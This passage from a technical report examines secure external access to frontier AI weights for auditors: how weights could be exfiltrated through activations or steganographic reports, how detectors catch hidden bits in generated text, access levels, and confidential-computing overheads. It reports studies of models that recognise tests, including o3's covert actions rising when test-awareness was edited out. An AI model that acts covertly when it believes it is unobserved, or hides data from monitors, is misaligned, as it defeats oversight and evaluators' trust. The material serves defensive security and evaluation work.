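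A research interface could apply the same principle by refusing any request that both steers a layer and exports that layer's activations. This would block the most efficient way of recovering a layer's weights, but it would also stop honest researchers from checking how a steering vector changes the computation. The owner might therefore allow the combination only under a much smaller quota.

### What a reviewer can notice

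Someone reviewing exported activations is unlikely to spot a theft, because a thief and an honest researcher may request identical data. For example, activations from before and after a matrix could help explain what the matrix does, but they could also reveal its weights.

Reviewers should therefore look at everything a researcher has exported, not just the latest file. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes this point about commercial services, where a thief has to send many queries. Each query looks plausible and may be only weak evidence of theft, but the evidence accumulates. Carlini and colleagues caution that attackers can often defeat such detectors.

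The owner could limit activation exports by counting how many input and output vectors have left for each weight matrix. A thief with 1,000 input-output pairs from an 8,192-wide matrix has 1,000 equations for the 8,192 unknowns in each row, so about 88% of the matrix remains undetermined. A thousand examples are often enough to train a probe, so this limit is more useful than a byte count alone. It's still an incomplete defence, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the thief might learn the part of the matrix that matters most.

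Review is even harder when the researcher's own program has read the weights and writes the report. Almost any report involves choices that don't affect its meaning, such as the order of the rows or which of several good examples to quote. A program can hide a message in these choices, a technique called steganography. Each free choice between two options can carry one bit. The report still looks ordinary, both to the reviewer and to an AI system that checks it.

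The owner's best response is to remove the choices that a program could use to encode weights in its results, by having trusted code sort the rows, round the figures and pick the examples at random. This works well for a table of scores but badly for free text, because every sentence can be worded in different ways. Approving the program before it runs also helps, but only if the reviewer recognises the code that makes the choices.

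### Checking text by running the model again

A more rigorous check exists for text that the model itself generates. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get almost the same text. Rinberg and colleagues use this repeatability to catch a hacked server that hides weights in its answers.

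The system logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server checks a random sample of the answers to see whether the model would have produced them. Small differences in GPU arithmetic sometimes change a token even without tampering, so the checker accepts any token that such a difference could have caused. If it would accept k different tokens at some position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable.

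Rinberg and colleagues proved limits on how much data an attacker could hide in a model's output under this kind of check, and measured those limits on four models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for hidden data, with false alarms on under 1% of tokens. A theft that would have taken one day would then take more than 200 days. The result assumes an honest checking server, logs that nobody can alter and no side channels.

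Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that if the earlier method raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, it flagged nearly every series of innocent answers and completely missed one kind of attack. Their method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

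Attackers who knew the seed did better by changing a token only where two candidates were almost tied, which is also where innocent differences occur. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they hid about 0.03 bits per token without raising an alarm in 250 answers. At that rate, 1.4 TB of weights would take about 370 trillion tokens, far more than any audit would generate. A 256-bit decryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 average-length answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method may slow the theft of a whole model enough but can't prevent that of small secrets.

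Checks like this are useful in an audit that returns only the model's answers. They don't help when the researcher is allowed to export activations, because a second server would compute the same activations and approve the release. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which a model reveals its weights while behaving as intended, and the matrix calculation is one of these.

### Whether anyone has shown a limit for research interfaces

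*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the 2026 glass-box proposal, claims that its egress pipeline "bounds extraction risk" and includes a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. The claim is believable as a limit on total bytes, which follows from simple counting, but much harder to justify as a guarantee that researchers can't reconstruct any valuable part of a model. That depends on which activations the instruments return and how well researchers can steer the model.

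Nobody appears to have proved or measured a limit on how much of the weights can leave through an interface that offers activations, steering and gradients together. Rinberg and colleagues' proofs cover only text, and McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report testing for one in the GLM-5.1 interface.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A team could put an open model behind the proposed interface, let skilled attackers make any permitted request, and measure how closely they could reproduce one of its layers from 100 MB, 1 GB and 10 GB of results. An owner could use those figures to set a quota for each operation. Until someone publishes them, a cautious owner would have to assume that every exported byte reveals a byte of the weights, and base the quota on the size of the smallest secret worth protecting.

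## What research each arrangement allows, and at what cost

A tight export quota slows theft of the weights, but it also limits what researchers can learn, as does every restriction on their code. How much this matters depends on whether outside researchers need to run arbitrary code beside the weights. Evaluators who apply known methods mostly ask for particular kinds of access, such as activations or fine-tuning, which the owner's own code could provide. Researchers who invent methods can't say in advance what they will need, so a fixed list of operations may always lag behind their needs.

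### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels are an attempt to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
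|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, some activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Also gradients, activations the evaluator can change, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

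Only the custom loss function clearly requires the researcher's own code. A loss function is the formula whose value training is meant to minimise, and a researcher with a new one has to supply it as a program. The owner could offer everything else in the table as a fixed operation.

Evaluators also have limited time. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. If the owner took a day to review each program, an evaluator with a week could run about five experiments that each built on the last, while the same evaluator might run five in a morning through a restricted interface.

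### What evaluators miss with less access

Some of the best evidence for deeper access concerns models that recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the written reasoning of its Mythos Preview model in 0.8% of cases. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, so an evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of it.

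A model's awareness that it may be in a test can change how it behaves. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove its speculation about being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Customers normally can't edit a model's reasoning, so an evaluator with ordinary access would have seen only the lower rate.

These results are strong evidence that researchers need more than prompts and answers, but only weak evidence that they need to run arbitrary code next to the weights. Researchers need only a text field to edit the model's reasoning, and a probe is a simple fixed operation. Apollo Research asks for unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, activations and steering, all of which a good interface could offer.

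New methods are a better argument for allowing arbitrary code. Anthropic later used another tool, a natural language autoencoder, and found signs of test awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model never mentioned it. A menu of tools could not have included this one before it was invented. But a tool that interprets activations can run in a second confidential VM if the owner lets enough activations out. Researchers most need to run code beside the weights when a method reads the weights themselves or has to intervene at many layers while the model is running.

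Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model won't be enough to judge whether it is scheming. Evaluators would also examine earlier versions, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Letting researchers run code more freely on the final weights wouldn't give them any of this evidence.

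### Research tasks under the four arrangements

In the table below, "demonstrated" means that someone has published a test of the task in a GPU confidential VM under that arrangement. "Possible" means that the design allows the task, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

| Research task | Approved code | Restricted interface | Confined code | Separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with secret prompts | Demonstrated with Gemini (Trask and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
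| Token probabilities | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Activation probes | Possible | Demonstrated for activation capture, on open weights (McCann-Sayles and Verma) | Possible | Possible |
| Steering | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, but slow at many layers |
| Gradients | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible if the owner's machine computes them |
| Fine-tuning | Possible | Possible on the researcher's data, blocked with a custom loss function | Possible | Possible on the researcher's data, blocked with a custom loss function |
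| New methods that need their own GPU programs | Possible after review | Blocked | Possible | Possible on exported activations, blocked on the weights |

Only two of the table's 28 cells describe something that has been demonstrated, and one of those demonstrations used a model that contained nothing secret. Confined code is the furthest from working on a GPU, though its column appears to allow the most research because a sandbox could in principle run anything.

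Researchers who write their own GPU programs would also have trouble measuring how fast those programs run on the protected machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode deliberately disables the usual tools for profiling GPU programs, because a profiler could leak protected data. The mode also restricts fine-grained timers, and the standard timing call can return a negative duration. Researchers would do better to develop and tune their programs on an ordinary GPU with an open model, then move them to the protected machine.

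### Why white-box research runs slower

Pour Demain's tests on Tinfoil's machines supply the only published measurements of white-box tools in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma compare three set-ups, each with confidential mode off and on:

| Set-up | Off | On | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock vLLM server | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Stock server without recorded GPU commands | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
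| Server with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma also give a range of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but the 38% figure in their table seems to be for another model, which they don't name.

To generate one token, the main processor sends the GPU hundreds of commands, each of which starts a small GPU program. vLLM normally records the sequence once, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and then replays it with a single command for each token. vllm-lens uses Python hooks that run on the main processor, and a replay would skip them. It therefore turns recording off, so the processor has to send every command separately.

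Confidential mode slows each of those commands, because each has to cross the encrypted link to the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic still runs at full speed. In the tests, confidential mode added 0.05 seconds with recording, 0.53 seconds without it, and 0.60 seconds with vllm-lens. Of that 0.60 seconds, about 0.48 came from the lack of recording and 0.07 from the hooks.

The percentages leave out a larger slowdown. Even with confidential mode off, the server with vllm-lens took 3.5 times as long as the stock server. With confidential mode on, it took 4.9 times as long (2.168 seconds against 0.445). Most of this slowdown comes from the tool's design, so it would also occur on an unprotected machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording every layer except those with hooks, which should help a lot when a researcher is studying only a few layers.

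### Blackwell benchmarks and vendors' figures

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the cost of a single command on a B200 GPU. It took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, or about 12 microseconds more. They estimate the extra time for each step of text generation as

extra time ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

Even with recording on, vLLM splits the sequence at every attention layer and sends about 185 commands per step. The formula predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of extra time, close to the measured 2.28. In an artificial test with no serving software, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without recording and 1.04 times as long with the whole step recorded.

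Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested B300 and H200 GPUs for Tinfoil. Their results and those of Asad and Grunseid cover a huge range:

| Test | GPUs | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens (McCann-Sayles and Verma) | Eight H200s | 33.4% more time |
| Well-configured server (Asad and Grunseid) | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3% less throughput |
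| Unpatched server (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Server tuned for confidential mode (Verma and Drean) | B300 | About 1% more time per token at best |
| Kimi K2.6 on vLLM (Verma and Drean) | Eight B300s | 49–118% more time per token |
| Fine-tuning (Verma and Drean) | Eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% less throughput |
| Training (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | About 10–13% cost |

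These rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models, software and workloads differ. The units also differ, since the 39% figure is lost throughput and the 33.4% figure for GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens is added time. A server that loses 39% of its throughput takes 1 / (1 − 0.39) = 1.64 times as long to finish a job, or 64% more time, which is nearly twice the overhead of GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens.

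Comparisons are safest within one study, where the team changed only one thing, as with the three Pour Demain set-ups. Verma and Drean provide a cross-check. They found that turning off recording in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead, compared with 22 in Pour Demain's tests.

Nobody appears to have published a test of vllm-lens on Blackwell in confidential mode. It could perform worse there than on Hopper, because Verma and Drean found that confidential mode makes sending a command take about 3.5 times as long on Blackwell and twice as long on Hopper.

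The low overheads that vendors quote are for ordinary inference. NVIDIA claims "minimal performance overheads" based on serving Qwen 3.5 with SGLang, one of the servers it has adapted to confidential mode. Trask and colleagues say their system for testing Gemini has less than 5% overhead, but they cite a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than their own measurement. Software that runs well on a normal GPU can run worse in confidential mode. Phala, which also sells confidential computing, found that one of vLLM's default scheduling settings saves about 3 milliseconds per step normally but adds about 4 in confidential mode.

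Fine-tuning for an audit would probably have overhead near the high end of the range. Evaluators often use LoRA because it trains few weights, but it sends the GPU nearly as many commands as full fine-tuning while giving it less arithmetic to do. In Verma and Drean's tests, LoRA lost about 30–32% of its throughput, compared with 18–21% for full fine-tuning.

Exporting large numbers of activations is slow for a different reason, the speed of the encrypted link. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured the usual fast method of copying data from the processor to the GPU at 55.7 GB per second normally and 4–11 GB per second in confidential mode. If copying in the other direction is about as fast, the 958 GB of activations that all 78 layers of GLM-5.1 produce for a million tokens would take 17 seconds to copy over one GPU's link normally and between 87 seconds and four minutes in confidential mode.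 Analysing the activations on the GPU and copying only the results would avoid most of this delay.

### Hours of human work

For small experiments, staff time can cost far more than the slower GPU, as it did in the 2024 trial with GPT-2. The published times for that trial, including the reported 28 minutes, cover only the joint call. They leave out internal approval, which Trask and colleagues had planned to time for each organisation. They also leave out the preparation before the call, when each side had to set up its own cluster of servers and at least one had to change its firewall rules. Participants said the process exposed too much technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

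Trask and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the Gemini pilots, although OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for working on them. More than 400 contributors developed PySyft over nearly a decade. Later audits can reuse the software, but each new pair of organisations still has to agree on a contract.

A restricted interface requires much of the work up front. If building it takes 600 hours and reviewing one experiment's code takes six, the interface starts to save time after 100 experiments, or somewhat later if maintenance is included. Nobody has published real figures for either. A single audit with ten experiments might not justify an interface, but a developer that expects several auditors for every new model would probably make up the hours spent building it quickly.

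Confinement needs the most development before anyone can use it, but little review afterwards. A second machine needs more hardware, and a secure room takes up the time of the researcher who travels there and the staff who escort them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the burden by following common standards and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. Government evaluators may help develop these standards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

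### What the owner can see and influence

Researchers reveal the most about their tests when the model owner has to approve their code. Even if the questions stay encrypted, the owner can guess a test's subject from its scoring program, for example if the program searches for the names of nerve agents.

A restricted interface needs no code from the researcher, but a log of requests could still show which layers and methods interest them, so the parties should agree on who can read it. Confined code and code in a second VM can stay private. In a secure room on the owner's site, staff may see the code and the person writing it.

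Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop the model from recognising a test, or the owner from influencing the audit in other ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. These assessments are usually governed by individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The paper recommends that auditors choose their own criteria and that companies be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A confidential VM can't provide these protections, so they have to come from the contract or the law.

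The hardware can also help guard against the owner supplying a different model for the test. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) examined whether evaluators who see only a model's outputs notice when someone has tampered with the model or replaced it. A standard scoring method accepted 88.6% of the tampered cases, and using GPT-5-nano as the judge raised this to 94.1%. A check of the model's identity accepted none. In one case, the substitute scored higher than the model it replaced.

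Attestation can provide such an identity check if the measured software also records a hash of the weights, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues.

### Repeating someone else's experiment

A second researcher who wants to check a result needs the same weights, software, prompts and settings, including the random seed. Attestation can show that the weights and software match. The settings are easiest to repeat through a restricted interface, because the researcher can send the same request again.

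Secret prompts make a score harder to reproduce, since publishing them would spoil the test. The researcher could publish a hash of the prompts with the score, then share the prompts privately with a second evaluator, who would run them in a new confidential VM. Once the test is no longer in use, the researcher could release the prompts, and anyone could check them against the hash.

The owner also has to keep the old model available. Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to the same version important for independent replication, but developers often replace models within months. If the contract ends with the first report, a second evaluator has no right under it to use the old model.

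Security updates also make results harder to reproduce. A new GPU driver changes the machine's measurements and might slightly change its arithmetic, so if a second researcher gets a different answer, that doesn't prove the first made a mistake. The owner could keep the old driver for an experiment that only sends prompts, but has good reason not to for one that runs the researcher's own GPU programs. In that case, the second researcher should first run an open model on both driver versions to see how much the update changes the results.
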